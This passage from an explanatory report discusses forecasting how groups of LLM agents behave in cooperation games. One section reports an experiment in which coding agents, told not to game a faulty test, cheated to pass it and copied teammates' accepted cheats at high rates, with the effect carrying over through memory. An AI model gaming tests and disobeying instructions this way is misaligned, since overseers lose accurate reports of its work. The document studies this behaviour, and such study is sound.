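A forecast based on teams of identical agents would have failed too. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target in every game, but when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the group reached it in 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B often contributed nothing in the last round, and the five Gemini agents gave exactly their share, which left no surplus to cover the shortfall. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents tended to give slightly more than their share, so their groups could cover it.

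Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, all playing at one table, they predicted that Qwen3-235B would spread, because whoever contributes least at a table earns the most there. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, they predicted that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would spread at moderate and high risk. These predictions are also untested. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments that could be used to test such forecasts. Populations of live models and classic strategies evolved as they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers recorded almost 32,000 of the models' decisions. An analyst could calculate a forecast from the payoffs in a tournament's first phase and check it against the later phases.

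### Cheating that spreads between agents

How an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group, even when the other agents don't affect its payoff. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test and told them to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6-Luna agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

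A Schelling diagram would not have revealed this, because seeing a teammate cheat changed what agents did but not the payoff from cheating. Suppose an accepted submission is worth 1 and a rejected one 0. A cheat passes the visible tests and an honest solution fails, whatever the teammates do, so the diagram consists of two flat lines with cheating on top. A forecaster using it would expect all agents to cheat, including those working alone.

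A table that recorded behaviour for each number of cheating teammates would have caught the effect. In one of Vaid's experiments, the record showed between zero and three accepted cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

An analyst could turn these rates into a forecast for a live team. If four GPT-4.1 agents start with an empty record and each cheats independently with probability 9%, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.91⁴, or about 31%. For sixteen agents, it is about 78%. Once one cheat is in the record, most of the team will probably cheat too in the next round. Agents working on the same problem aren't independent, so the true chances are probably lower, but the calculation shows how cheating that is rare in single agents can become common in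 large teams.

But such a table would need separate entries for what agents see of their co-players' work and what they are told about it, because the number of cheating teammates isn't enough to index it. With no cheat in view, GPT-5.6-Luna's cheating rate rose from 7% to 44% when a lone agent's prompt included a note that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

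Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A forecast based on only one problem would have been badly wrong about the other.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. For this model, the cheating rate measured when it worked alone would have been a good forecast for the team.

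### When to measure the table again

A new model version is a new policy, even if its role and prompt stay the same. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, while the newer models nearly always defected. A table built with GPT-4o would have been misleading about the newer models.

The effects of changing the prompt are harder to predict. Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split. Four of the five models contributed about as much as before or slightly more, but Qwen3-235B's average rose from 18 units to 35. Rewording the rules had little effect on most models' contributions, but one version cut Grok 4.20's from 35 to 21. Stating the goal had the largest effect. At zero risk, where contributing only lowers a player's payoff, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 21 units under the original prompt and 18 under neutral wording. It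 gave almost nothing when the neutral prompt added that only its own final payoff mattered.

An analyst can't guess which of these edits will matter, which is another reason to measure several wordings from the start. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) sets out a design for this that keeps the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies the agent's persona, instruction framing and memory format, with 30 simulations per condition.

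Memory should be checked separately because it determines how long an agent's experience affects its behaviour. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of Vaid's agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate of cheating was 39%. Switching from full transcripts to notes would therefore change a table for this task considerably. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the number of past rounds agents could see made little difference when they played repeatedly with one partner, but when partners changed, agents cooperated more when they could see fewer rounds.

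Repeating every simulation after each change would take a lot of compute for a large group. With 25 agents, two policies and one crossing, an analyst can start by rerunning seven of the 26 profiles. Those with 0, 1, 24 and 25 cooperators show whether fear and greed are still present, and the three around the crossing show whether it has moved. If any of the comparisons changes sign, the analyst needs to measure the whole table again. This shortcut would miss a new crossing elsewhere, so it suits a reworded prompt better than a new model. For agents that keep notes over weeks of deployment, the analyst should run the same check on agents given copies of the current notes, since agents that start with empty notes may no longer behave like the deployed ones.
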